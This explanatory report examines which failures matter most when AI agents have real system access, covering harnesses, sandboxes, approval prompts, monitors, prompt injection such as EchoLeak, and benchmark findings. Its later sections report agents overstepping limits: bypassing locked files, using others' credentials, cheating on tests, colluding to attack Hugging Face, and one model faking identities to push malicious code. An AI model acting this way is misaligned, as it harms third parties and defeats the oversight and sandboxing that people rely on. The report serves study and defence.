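# Which failures dominate when AI agents have real system access

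## What an agent with system access is, and what a threat model does

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses which tools to call and acts on the results. A chatbot without tools only produces text, and a person has to act on it before anything else happens. An agent with tools can run a command on a computer, change a database, send an email or move money, and its user may see the result only afterwards. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted the production database (the one behind the live site) of a business called SaaStr. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, gathered 253 agent incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, some involving an attacker and many not. People who deploy agents have to decide which of these failures to guard against first, and that decision depends on how an agent works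 and what it can access.

### One task, step by step

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for developers, gives an example that starts with the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The file auth.ts contains a program's login code, and the tests are short programs that check it. The software around the model, which developers call the harness, puts the request into a prompt with standing instructions, the conversation so far and a list of the available tools. The model responds with a request to run the tests. The harness runs them, and three fail. In the next round, the model requests the contents of auth.ts and its test file. It then requests an edit and a second run of the tests, and all three pass. Finally, it produces a message to the user that the bug is fixed, with no tool call, and the loop stops.

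The model acts on the computer only through a harness, the program that carries out its tool calls. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model emits text that requests a tool call, the harness carries out the call and appends the output to the prompt, and the model then works from the longer prompt. So the user's instructions and the contents of any file or web page the agent opens end up in the same prompt. Codex labels messages by role to mark how much weight each should have, but the model still has to tell an instruction from text that merely looks like one. A wrong conclusion from an early round also stays in the prompt, and later rounds build on it.

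A model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. One request can set off hundreds of tool calls, which may fill the window. When that happens, both Codex and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, replace the conversation with a summary. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost at that point, and advises users to put lasting rules in a separate file. If a user types "leave the live database alone" at the start of a long session, those words may no longer be in the prompt three hours later.

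### Where the access comes from

Agents mostly get their access from whoever starts them. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* states, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." The command line, or shell, is a text window that programmers use to operate a computer, so this includes deleting files, installing software and publishing code. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* explains that OpenAI's agent likewise runs with a real user's permissions unless something restricts it.

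A developer's machine also tends to hold credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that remote systems use to check that a request is authorized. Commands the agent runs can often read any credentials that the user's own programs can read. If an engineer has saved a key to the company's cloud account, an agent that can read the key can use it just as the engineer can.

Other agents get access in other ways. A mail assistant can send and delete messages in the user's mailbox. A browser agent may work in a browser where the user has already signed in, so a website can't easily distinguish the agent from the user. Wang and colleagues recreated one such incident offline, and in their copy agents used the browser's saved sign-in to enter the restricted area of a government health portal. A wallet agent signs cryptocurrency transfers.

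Many agents also load tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets an agent call tools published by other parties. A program that offers such tools is an MCP server. Bolin notes that an MCP server can change its list of tools in the middle of a conversation. The tools may therefore have changed since the user approved the server. Bolin also notes that the restrictions Codex places on its own shell do not extend to MCP tools, which have to enforce their own.

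An agent's permissions are everything its credentials and tools technically let it do. Its scope is what a reasonable user would understand themselves to have authorised. If a user asks the agent to fix auth.ts, the scope covers running the tests and editing a few files, even though the agent could use the same shell to publish the company's code or shut down its servers.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists excessive tool access, meaning more tools than a task needs, among the factors that can contribute to an incident. Security engineers have long addressed this problem with least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task needs. Least privilege is awkward to apply to agents because nobody can list in advance every command that a debugging session will require. Wiesen ran into this difficulty with AppContainer, a sandbox built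 into Windows. AppContainer provides strong isolation, but it is meant for apps whose developers can specify their needs up front, while Codex may use whatever shells, package managers and build tools the job requires.

### What stands between a decision and its effect

A sandbox is a restricted environment for running programs. The operating system launches each command with reduced permissions, and every program the command starts inherits the same limits. By default, Codex can read files almost anywhere on the machine, but it can write only inside the folder where the user started it and cannot access the network.

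These limits have to hold even for a program that ignores them. OpenAI's first sandbox for Windows tried to block network access by pointing the usual settings at a dead address. This stopped common tools from connecting, but a program that opened its own connection could still reach the network. Wiesen judged this too weak. The current version runs commands under a separate Windows account, and the firewall blocks that account's outgoing traffic.

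When a task needs something outside the sandbox, the harness uses an approval prompt to show the user the proposed action and waits for a yes or no. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the sandbox determines what Codex can technically do, and the approval policy determines when it must stop and ask. If the user refuses, Claude Code returns the refusal to the model as the result of the tool call, and the model typically tries another approach or reports that it cannot continue.

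Approval prompts depend on people reading them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the figure alone proves little. Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work, and partway through each session a single prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts, which fits the "approval fatigue" described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. This result should be discounted somewhat because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and because Anthropic was arguing for its own replacement for the prompts. But many real users have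 given up on the prompts, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them.

Anthropic's replacement is a monitor, a program (often another model) that checks what the agent does. This one checks each tool call before it runs and blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. It stopped 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans have used it by default instead of asking the user. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent told to set up read-only access to billing chose a role with full control of the cloud account, and the monitor caught the mismatch.

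Monitoring can also take place after an agent has acted. OpenAI (2026) describes how its security staff use Codex's logs in this way. When an alert flags something unusual, a second agent compares the user's original request with the tool calls and approvals that followed, and passes its analysis to a person. The logs help staff work out whether the behaviour was normal, an honest mistake or something worse.

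If all of this fails, the user needs a backup. Claude Code copies each file before editing it, so the user can reverse a bad change to auth.ts in seconds. Anthropic says these copies cannot undo actions on remote systems such as databases and deployments, where an agent with wide access can do some of its worst damage. A company may keep its own copies of a database, but it cannot take back an email that a stranger has already received.

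### Threat models

A threat model is a statement of who or what causes harm, by what route, and to what asset. It is the usual tool for deciding what to protect against and how much of each protection to build. The Threat Modeling Manifesto, written by fifteen practitioners, reduces threat modeling to four questions: what the team is building, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the result is good enough.

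For the agent that repairs auth.ts, a team's threat model might describe an outsider who hides an instruction in a code package. The agent reads the package and follows the instruction, and the outsider obtains the company's cloud keys. A threat model based on the Replit incident might instead describe an agent that runs tests as part of its task. The tests use the live database, and customer records disappear. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the incident in this form. Software that searches incoming text for planted instructions may protect the cloud keys, and giving the tests their own temporary database protects the customer records, but neither measure prevents the other failure.

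The words "or what" make the definition include accidents. *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, published in 2012 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), takes this broad view, listing human error, equipment failure and natural disaster as sources of threat along with hostile attack. In its example, a server that goes offline is equally unavailable whether the cause is an outside attack, sabotage by an administrator, an administrator's mistake, a hardware fault or a power cut.

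Usage varies, though, even within NIST. NIST's glossary entry *threat modeling* defines the practice in terms of the "attack and defense sides" of a system, and Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* notes that some people in security use "threat" to mean the attacker. A team that starts from the narrower meaning may never list the tests that wipe a live database, because nobody is attacking the system. The Manifesto's warning against paying too much attention to adversaries applies here.

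Teams can usually think of far more threats than they can address. Someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and every additional approval prompt takes attention that, judging by Anthropic's figures, is already running out. Teams therefore have to rank the threats. NIST's approach is to estimate how likely each event is and how much damage it would do, then combine the two into a level of risk. The likelihood estimate covers both the chance that the event occurs and the chance that it then causes harm.

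Attacks and accidents call for different evidence at this step. NIST has assessors consider the adversary's intent, capability and choice of targets for an attack, and historical records and other data for an accident. Agents have had real system access for only a short time, so there are few historical records, and a ranking of failures depends a good deal on who has collected which data.

### Five candidates and three kinds of evidence

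Five failures compete for the top of the ranking. One event can involve several of them at once, but on the auth.ts task they might look like this:

- Exceeding scope: the agent repairs the login code and then also puts it on the live site, which the user never authorised.
- Harm within granted permissions: the agent runs the tests with access that it validly holds, in pursuit of the task it was set, and the tests wipe the live database.
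- Prompt injection: the agent follows an instruction from an untrusted source, such as a comment in a stranger's code.
- Data exfiltration: passwords or customer records reach someone who should not have them, for instance because the agent pastes a log into a public bug report.
- Compounding error: the agent misreads the first failing test, and each later edit builds on the misreading until the damage far exceeds the original mistake.

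Much of the public evidence on how often these happen and how severe they are comes from incident databases, red teams and bug bounties. An incident database collects public reports of events in which AI systems caused or could have caused harm. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) presents one with 487 records involving agents. A red team attacks a system with its owner's consent to find weaknesses, as the safety company Apollo Research did when it inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions to test Anthropic's monitor. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws.

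Kumar and colleagues separate realised harm, which a real party suffered, from harm that a researcher has only shown to be possible. The Replit deletion is realised harm. In June 2025 researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak a company's data. The registry lists this as a demonstration because no source documented a customer who lost anything.

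## Why the five failures overlap, and what it means for one to dominate

The Copilot demonstration, which security researchers call EchoLeak, fits several of the five failures. The crafted email was a prompt injection, and the leak it caused was data exfiltration. Copilot also exceeded its scope, because no user had asked it to send company data to a stranger. If Copilot had saved the email's instruction and acted on it again in later sessions, leaking more each time, the leak would also have been a compounding error.

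The five failures overlap because the terms describe different aspects of an incident. Prompt injection is a cause, and data exfiltration is an outcome. Scope and permissions concern how an act relates to the authority behind it, and compounding error describes how events unfold. Comparing how common prompt injection and data exfiltration are is a bit like comparing how many drivers die from icy roads and from head injuries, since one incident can count as both.

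Published lists mix these questions too. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, has one for agents. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), which announces the list, gives well-known cases one label each. It puts EchoLeak under "agent goal hijack", which is a cause, and the Replit deletion under "rogue agents", which describes the agent's conduct. When Kumar and colleagues applied the same ten categories to their registry and allowed several per record, 350 of the 451 records the list covered received more than one. *Owner-Harm* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) lists eight ways an agent can damage the organisation that deploys it. The eight include both "hijacking" and "credential leak", although a hijacked agent may well leak credentials. Zhang and Jiang accept that one incident may span several categories.

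### Permission, scope and harm

Exceeding scope and causing harm within granted permissions are the hardest two failures to tell apart. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) distinguishes the actions that the system permits from the smaller set that the agent's instructions assign to it. It defines exceeding scope as changing something through an action that is permitted but not assigned.

Actions both inside and outside D can cause harm. In one of Kanchi's simulations, two agents each handle a security incident and compete for a single escalation slot, which goes to the more severe incident. An agent can delay its rival by lowering the severity of the rival's incident, an action outside D. It can also overstate the severity of its own incident, an action inside D. Kanchi tested two defences that check whether an action belongs to the agent's assignment. Both blocked every action outside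 D, and avoidable missed deadlines fell from over a third of episodes to at most 1 in 40, but neither defence detected the overstatement.

Kanchi could give an exact definition of D because each simulated agent had a written record of its responsibilities. Most users supply no such record. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user who writes "triage these tickets", which states a goal and leaves the model to infer a chain of operations. OAuth, the usual standard for giving one program access to another, can express that an agent may read files, but not which files the task concerns, who may receive them or when the task is over. (OAuth calls its grants "scopes", although they are permissions in the sense used here.) *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes that whoever starts a session should declare in advance the task and the resources it needs, so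 that software can check whether an action is relevant as well as permitted. Without such a declaration, someone has to judge afterwards what a reasonable user meant.

Scope has to be judged by the step the agent chose, as the user would have understood it beforehand. No reasonable user authorises the loss of customer records, so if scope covered every consequence of a step, every harmful act would exceed it and nothing would count as harm within granted permissions. The user in the auth.ts example wanted the tests run, so running them is within scope even if they turn out to wipe a live database.

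### One deletion, five versions

An invented example shows how the labels shift. A user at an online shop asks an agent to clean up the test database and gives it the password. The user doesn't know that a colleague keeps the live site's customer records in the same database. The agent deletes everything older than a month, including 4,000 customer records. Nobody attacked the agent, and it took the kind of step the user asked for, with access the user gave it. The label is harm within granted permissions, and the outcome is data loss.

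Now suppose that a web page suggested the deletion. The agent looks up how to shrink a database and finds a page with an instruction to empty the customers table. If the agent follows it, the same deletion counts as prompt injection. Agents do need to use some of what they read, and *MobileGrail* (2026), a paper on safety checks for phone agents, lets information from the environment fill in missing details of a task but not authorise additional operations. By that rule, an agent asked to delete old rows could take the right command from a page, but the page could not add the customers table to the job.

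The person who wrote such a page need not be hostile. Wang and colleagues took 208 sessions in which an agent had caused harm, removed outside text just before the harmful step, and had the same model choose that step again five times. Removing the text cut the harm by at least half in 13 sessions where an attacker had written it, and in 21 where a third party had written it and no attacker was involved. Classification schemes differ on whether an attacker is required. Kumar and colleagues require one for "agent goal hijack", so honest but bad advice from a web page would not qualify.

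If the user had instead written "leave the customers table alone", the same deletion would exceed the agent's scope. Wang and colleagues distinguish "instruction disregard", where the agent breaks an explicit rule, from "goal overreach", where it leaves its scope to pursue its goal. Here, both count as exceeding scope.

The found credential is a less obvious case. The user's password doesn't allow deletions, but the agent finds an administrator's password in an old script and uses that. Nobody gave the agent this access, so the harm falls outside its granted permissions, even though the database accepts the password and technically permits the deletion. This also counts as exceeding scope, although it would also fit a separate category on OWASP's list, "identity and privilege abuse".

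In the last version, the agent accidentally breaks a link between two tables. It makes one repair after another, each adding to the damage, and after ten such mistakes it deletes the customers table to rebuild it. This is a compounding error, because the agent's attempts to recover from its own mistakes led to the deletion.

The shop loses the same 4,000 records in all five versions. The outcome can also change while the cause stays the same. If the agent in the original version had first copied the records to a public folder as a backup, and a stranger had downloaded them, the cause would still be harm within granted permissions, but the outcome would include data exfiltration.

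### The classification rule and what it hides

From here on, this report classifies each incident by the cause closest to the agent's decision and records the outcome separately. Wang and colleagues label their incidents this way. If an agent deletes the wrong database, they record "wrong target" even if the task was also unclear, and they record the harm and any adversary separately. Computer security has a precedent in VERIS, a vocabulary for describing incidents. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Mapping Methodology*, VERIS has separate entries for who acted, what they did, which asset they affected and how.

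Giving each incident a single cause label makes the shares of the causes add up to 100%. It also excludes data exfiltration from the comparison of causes, because exfiltration is an outcome. Exfiltration can still be the most common or most expensive outcome, but that ranking compares it with other outcomes, such as data loss and stolen money.

The rule's biggest drawback is that it hides earlier causes. Ezell and colleagues treat an incident as a chain in which the agent's immediate error arises from the design of the system and the circumstances of its use. In their analysis of EchoLeak, Copilot's software failed to filter the malicious input and the harmful output, an attacker had put an email in the inbox, and the model then complied with it. Each link would need a different fix. In the shop example, the nearest cause is that the agent did not check whose records it was deleting. But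 moving the live records out of the test database would have protected them in most of the five versions, including those with a different label.

Harm can also have several causes close to the decision. Wang and colleagues tried other single edits on their 208 harmful sessions, such as removing the task's request for the harmful step or adding a warning about the hazard. At least one edit revealed a cause in only 118 sessions. In 62 of those, about half, two or more different edits each cut the harm by at least half.

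The rule undercounts compounding errors the most. If an agent misreads a table's name at the start of a session and deletes the wrong table three hours later, the cause nearest to the deletion is a wrong target, so the rule labels the incident as harm within granted permissions. The label leaves out how the early misreading led to the deletion. A low count of compounding errors is therefore weak evidence that they are rare.

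Finally, the immediate cause is often hard to establish from public reports. Ezell and colleagues could not tell whether Copilot had mistaken the email's commands for a user's request or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Wang and colleagues tested their labels by having another model relabel 72 incidents without seeing the original labels. The two sets of labels matched for 66 incidents on whether there was an attacker, but for only 55 on the cause. Claims about how many incidents involved an attacker therefore deserve more confidence than claims about what caused the incidents.

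### Two readings of misuse

People sometimes call harm within granted permissions "misuse within granted permissions", which can mean two different things. The Queensland Government's *Vocabulary for event recording and incident sharing framework overview* gives the VERIS definition of misuse as the use of entrusted resources or privileges "for any purpose or manner contrary to that which was intended". The Open Risk Manual's *Misuse* adds that the act may or may not be malicious, and that only parties the organisation trusts to some degree, such as insiders and partners, can commit it.

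The definition could apply to the agent or to the person using it. An agent may use valid access harmfully while pursuing its task, as in the shop, or a person may use a permitted agent to do harm, as when an employee has it collect customer records to sell. Harm within granted permissions covers only the first case. In the second, checking the agent's actions against the user's request would not help, because the agent is doing what its user wants.

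Catalogues differ in how they treat dishonest users. Wang and colleagues leave out incidents in which an agent did what its malicious owner wanted. Under Kumar and colleagues' rules, an agent operated by an adversary falls under "rogue agents", as does an agent that misbehaves on its own. Incidents in which an outsider steers someone else's agent through planted text belong under prompt injection.

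Some cases are hard to sort this way. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) notes that an attacker can exploit an agent's broad permissions without compromising the agent, so the system formally authorises an act the organisation didn't want. Kanchi describes an insider who changes only the list of actions shown to an agent. In Kanchi's experiment, when two agents were in competition and the list included interfering with the rival's work, along with the payoff for doing so, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in all 52 episodes. It never did so when the list omitted that action, even though the tool remained available. The log would show an agent misbehaving with valid access, and an investigator might never look for the insider. Kanchi calls this "attribution laundering". Some incidents that look like an agent's own failure could in principle start this way, though Kanchi's evidence comes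 from simulations.

### Four measures of dominance

Even with agreed labels, "dominates" can mean several things, such as happening most often or causing the largest losses. In internet crime, these two measures give very different rankings. SecurityWeek reports that the FBI received about a million complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. Phishing and spoofing made up nearly a fifth of complaints, more than any other type, followed by extortion and investment fraud. Yet phishing is missing from the ten costliest types listed by IC3, the FBI's complaint centre. Investment fraud cost $8.6 billion, about 41% of the total, and extortion only about $122 million. Some phishing probably led to losses that the FBI counts under another heading, so overlapping labels affect these rankings too.

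For agents, four measures matter:

- Number of incidents: how many reports a failure accounts for, including demonstrated attacks if the catalogue admits them.
- Share of realised harm: the fraction of incidents with a real victim that the failure accounts for.
- Rate per unit of exposure: incidents divided by the number of sessions, actions or hours in which agents were at work.
- Expected loss: how much damage the failure is likely to do over a given period, after whatever the victims can recover.

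The first two need only a collection of reports, although what counts as one incident depends on convention. Kumar and colleagues count an attack campaign as one incident, however many victims it had. They also warn that public reports lack exposure figures, so nobody can calculate a rate from their registry. They left financial losses out of their analysis because too few sources include them.

Laboratory experiments can measure a rate of harm because the total number of sessions is known, but those sessions differ from ordinary use. The five models that Wang and colleagues tested caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions, and the researchers had put a hazard in every session. The rate in ordinary use also depends on how often agents meet the hazard. If a hazard occurs in one real session in 1,000 and an agent causes harm in a quarter of those sessions, the rate is one in 4,000.

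Expected loss combines the rate with severity:

Expected loss = exposure × rate × mean unrecovered loss

Unrecovered loss is what remains after backups, refunds and repairs. The formula is a numerical version of NIST's combination of likelihood and damage.

Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent sessions in a year. In 50 cases, an agent causes harm while acting within its granted permissions, and because the company has good backups, the mean unrecovered loss is $400. Prompt injection succeeds twice, with a mean unrecovered loss of $50,000. The company's red team also demonstrates 60 successful injections that cause no harm.

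| Measure | Harm within granted permissions | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Number of incidents, with demonstrations | 50 | 62 |
| Share of realised harm (52 incidents) | 96% | 4% |
| Rate per session | 0.05% | 0.002% |
| Expected loss per year | 100,000 × 0.0005 × $400 = $20,000 | 100,000 × 0.00002 × $50,000 = $100,000 |

Prompt injection has more incidents and a higher expected loss, while harm within granted permissions ranks higher on the other two measures. The rates also depend on which sessions count as exposed. If only 2,000 sessions read text from strangers, the rate of prompt injection among them is 0.1%, twice the rate of harm within granted permissions. Expected loss stays the same because the higher rate applies to fewer sessions.

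A team that has to pay for defences will usually care most about expected loss, since it can compare that figure with what a defence costs. Expected loss is also the hardest of the four to estimate. In the invented company, harm within granted permissions would have the highest expected loss if its mean unrecovered loss rose from $400 to more than $2,000, which could happen after a few failed backups. The figure for prompt injection is based on only two incidents, so one more leak could change it a lot. Some losses, such as a family's only photographs, have no obvious price.

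## Exceeding the scope of the task

An agent can exceed its scope by breaking an explicit rule, crossing a limit the user left unstated, or leaving its assigned environment. Suppose the agent that repairs auth.ts also puts the new login code on the live site. If the user had told it not to, the agent broke a rule. If the user never mentioned the live site, the agent misjudged an unstated limit. If the agent also got around a sandbox that blocked network access, it left its assigned environment too. Clearer instructions may help with unstated limits, but they do little when an agent ignores the instructions it already has.

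### Guessing what the user meant

Users rarely list everything an agent should leave alone. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a casual request to tidy up a folder of five files. Two are junk, two belong to the project, and one is the only copy of the credentials for a live system. A careful agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest. Claude Code, running the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five. A test that checked only whether the junk was gone would have counted this as a success.

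Qu and colleagues call such actions overeager. If A is the set of actions that the prompt authorises, explicitly or implicitly, then an action x is overeager when:

x ∉ A, and x either changes something or reads sensitive data

This definition is broader than Kanchi's, which covers only changes. An agent that opens a file of passwords it doesn't need has exceeded its scope even if it changes nothing.

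The benchmark has 500 scenarios, and the researchers ran about 7,500 sessions with four coding agents and six models. Every request was harmless, and an agent could complete it without crossing a limit. For a separate set of 76 scenarios, they wrote two versions of each prompt, which differed only in whether a section stated the authorised scope. Claude Code, running the model GLM-4.6, overstepped in none of the 76 scenarios when the prompt stated the scope and in 13 (17.1%) when it did not. With Sonnet 4.6, the rate rose from 3.9% to 15.8% without the stated scope.

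The researchers picked these 76 scenarios by hand. When they also varied other features at random, such as the style of the prompt and the number of distracting files, the gap for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. Stating the scope can therefore make a large difference, but the average benefit may be much smaller.

The harness also affected how often the model overstepped. Sonnet 4.6 did so in 27.7% of sessions in Claude Code but in only 1.1% in OpenHands, which more often stops to ask before continuing. The researchers had switched off the permission checks, so these figures don't cover sessions in which a user reads and answers approval prompts.

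*SNARE*, a follow-up by Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of 10,000 sessions. Its software favoured scenarios that had already triggered such behaviour and added mild pressure to them, so the figure doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary use. The harness explained 56% of the variation between combinations of agent and model, and the model explained 21%. The harness mattered in both benchmarks, but OpenHands, the most cautious agent in the earlier one, had the highest rate in *SNARE*, at 57.2% with the model GLM-5. The scenarios and most of the models differed between the two benchmarks.

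### Continuing real coding sessions

Models sometimes recognise an invented scenario as a test and change their behaviour. To make this less likely, Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one off partway through, and had another model play the user and the computer from there. They tested three models in three situations, for a total of 900 audits.

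| Situation | What counted as overstepping | Rate per 100 audits, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own login fails, and a colleague's is in a nearby file | Using the colleague's login | 1 to 6 |
| The user only asks questions | Editing, creating or deleting files | 6 to 31 |
| The task requires a change to a locked file | Unlocking the file or getting around the lock | 87 to 94 |

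The rates for the locked file are hard to interpret because an agent could reasonably mistake the lock for a fault. Lim and Neo therefore repeated those audits with an explicit rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. With this rule, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro no longer got around the lock in any audit. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, still did so in 13 of 100 audits. In one of them, it called the rule "a hard constraint from the project" in its reasoning and then concluded, "I need to work around it."

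Most of the overstepping was mild. About seven in ten audits received the lowest score for overeagerness on a scale from 1 to 10. The rate for questions includes cases where the agent edited only comments or documentation, which a human reviewer did not count. The rate for the colleague's login may be too low, because in some audits the agent never came across it.

The continuations seem to have been realistic. A judge model rated them about as realistic as the sessions they came from, and the agent voiced suspicion that it was in a test in only five of the 900 audits. But the audits don't measure how often agents encounter a locked file or a colleague's login in ordinary work, so the rates apply only when an agent is already in such a situation.

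### Pressure to finish

With a locked file or a rejected login, the agent cannot finish the task as asked without overstepping. It can stop and tell the user, or it can look for another way. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, models this choice as a series of attempts. On each attempt, the agent completes the task within scope with probability s, stops safely with probability g, or exceeds its scope with probability e. Otherwise it tries again. If these probabilities stay constant and h = s + g + e, the chance that the agent has exceeded its scope within K attempts is:

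F(K) = (e / h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

As K grows, this approaches e / h. Suppose an agent has a 9% chance of success and a 1% chance of exceeding its scope on each attempt. If it never gives up, it eventually exceeds its scope in 10% of sessions. If the task is impossible, s is zero, and the chance of exceeding scope reaches 63% after 100 attempts and approaches 100% with more. Giving the agent a 4% chance of stopping on each attempt at an impossible task lowers the long-run chance to 20%.

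The real probabilities likely change during a session, and Bouke found no evaluation that published enough data to estimate all of them. But Bouke cites some evidence that stopping matters, from ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests contradict the instructions, so that an agent can pass only by cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of one set of tasks, but on only 9% when it could flag a task for a person to look at.

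The harness also has to let the agent stop. In one of the incidents Bouke reviewed, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but a misconfiguration blocked the command. The agent tried to give up seven more times.

Bouke also splits e into two factors, the chance that the agent tries something out of scope and the chance that the environment lets it succeed. Of the 22 incidents in the review, 19 involved open internet access from an environment that should have been isolated. Incident reports mostly describe attempts that succeeded, so they provide little evidence of how many attempts a sandbox blocked.

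### What developers and evaluators have recorded

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps that were clearly against the user's intention. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, took 18 of the cases from its own capability tests, choosing the most interesting of more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating. Another 24 come from public documents, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

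The catalogue records what agents have done, but it can't show how often they do it. Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about its models, supplied 21 of the 44 cases, which partly reflects how much Anthropic discloses. Thirteen of those 21 came from the card for one model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic reported that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions of that model.

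METR scored each of the 44 cases for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its scope. It found both in 25 cases. No agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases.

Developers could better estimate how often agents exceed their task, because they can count the sessions in which nothing went wrong. They have published examples from monitoring their own staff's use of agents, which show that agents overstep in real work but not how often. Lim and Neo cite one from OpenAI, in which GPT-5.6 Sol copied access tokens to a remote machine to restart a stalled job, although the user had only asked it to keep the job alive.

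The closest thing to a base rate comes from Anthropic, which searched a large set of transcripts after its models had reached real systems during cybersecurity tests. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. The review found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe, which suggests that severe cases of that kind are rare. It doesn't show how often agents exceed their scope in general, because the search was for a particular kind of serious incident, not for agents that edit a file when the user has only asked a question.

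### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into software and retrieve a hidden code. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

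According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained limited private data and gained credentials for the company's messaging platform. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on July 19, eleven days after the agents had set up the message board. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

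OpenAI had asked the agents to attack the test software, but nobody had authorised them to attack Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part. They got in partly with credentials that other people had accidentally exposed on the internet, but finding the credentials did not give the agents permission to use them. Many agents recognised the problem, and one described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized". METR found that agents joined anyway because they thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers. When one agent hesitated over whether to run unauthorised code, another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Acting on such a message is similar to falling for a prompt injection, because the instruction comes from a source the agent has no reason to trust.

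The pressure to finish was unusually strong. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

This assumes that both of OpenAI's percentages refer to the same 898 tasks. OpenAI also reports that the agents rarely gave up, and that an earlier training run had reinforced increasingly complex forms of cheating. Many agents already had the correct code for their task. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to pass a second check, which examined how they had obtained the code. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the attack did not improve their scores.

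METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and read about 1,300 transcripts. AI agents did much of the analysis, and METR says these agents are often unreliable. OpenAI set the period the investigators could examine and could redact their findings, though METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

Wang and colleagues recreated the beginning of the incident offline. They ran 70 agents at a time, half of them without a key they needed. When a configuration file listed a shared message board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted a request for one. When the file listed a read-only service instead, no agent posted. In another version, they added a sentence about scoring and a rule against messaging other agents, but 39 of 50 agents without a key still posted. In this experiment, changing what the agents could see of their environment prevented posting much better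 than a rule did.

### The test of Claude Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had a serious incident that month. Its *Incident Report* describes a challenge in which agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. Some agents instead acted against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent running Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

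Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs, 1 of 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs, and none of the 44 runs across the other five models.

Unlike the OpenAI agents, these agents did not escape from their sandbox. AISI had deliberately given them internet access to download tools and had not told them to leave outsiders alone, so they broke no explicit rule about how to use the internet. They still exceeded their scope, because no reasonable person who sets a puzzle on a simulated network expects the agent to deceive a stranger.

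Pressure explains some of this overstepping. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without exceeding its scope. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

Another possible explanation is that Mythos 5 thought the people were part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the test in simulated copies. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A sincere mistake about the setting therefore can't explain all of this behaviour. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

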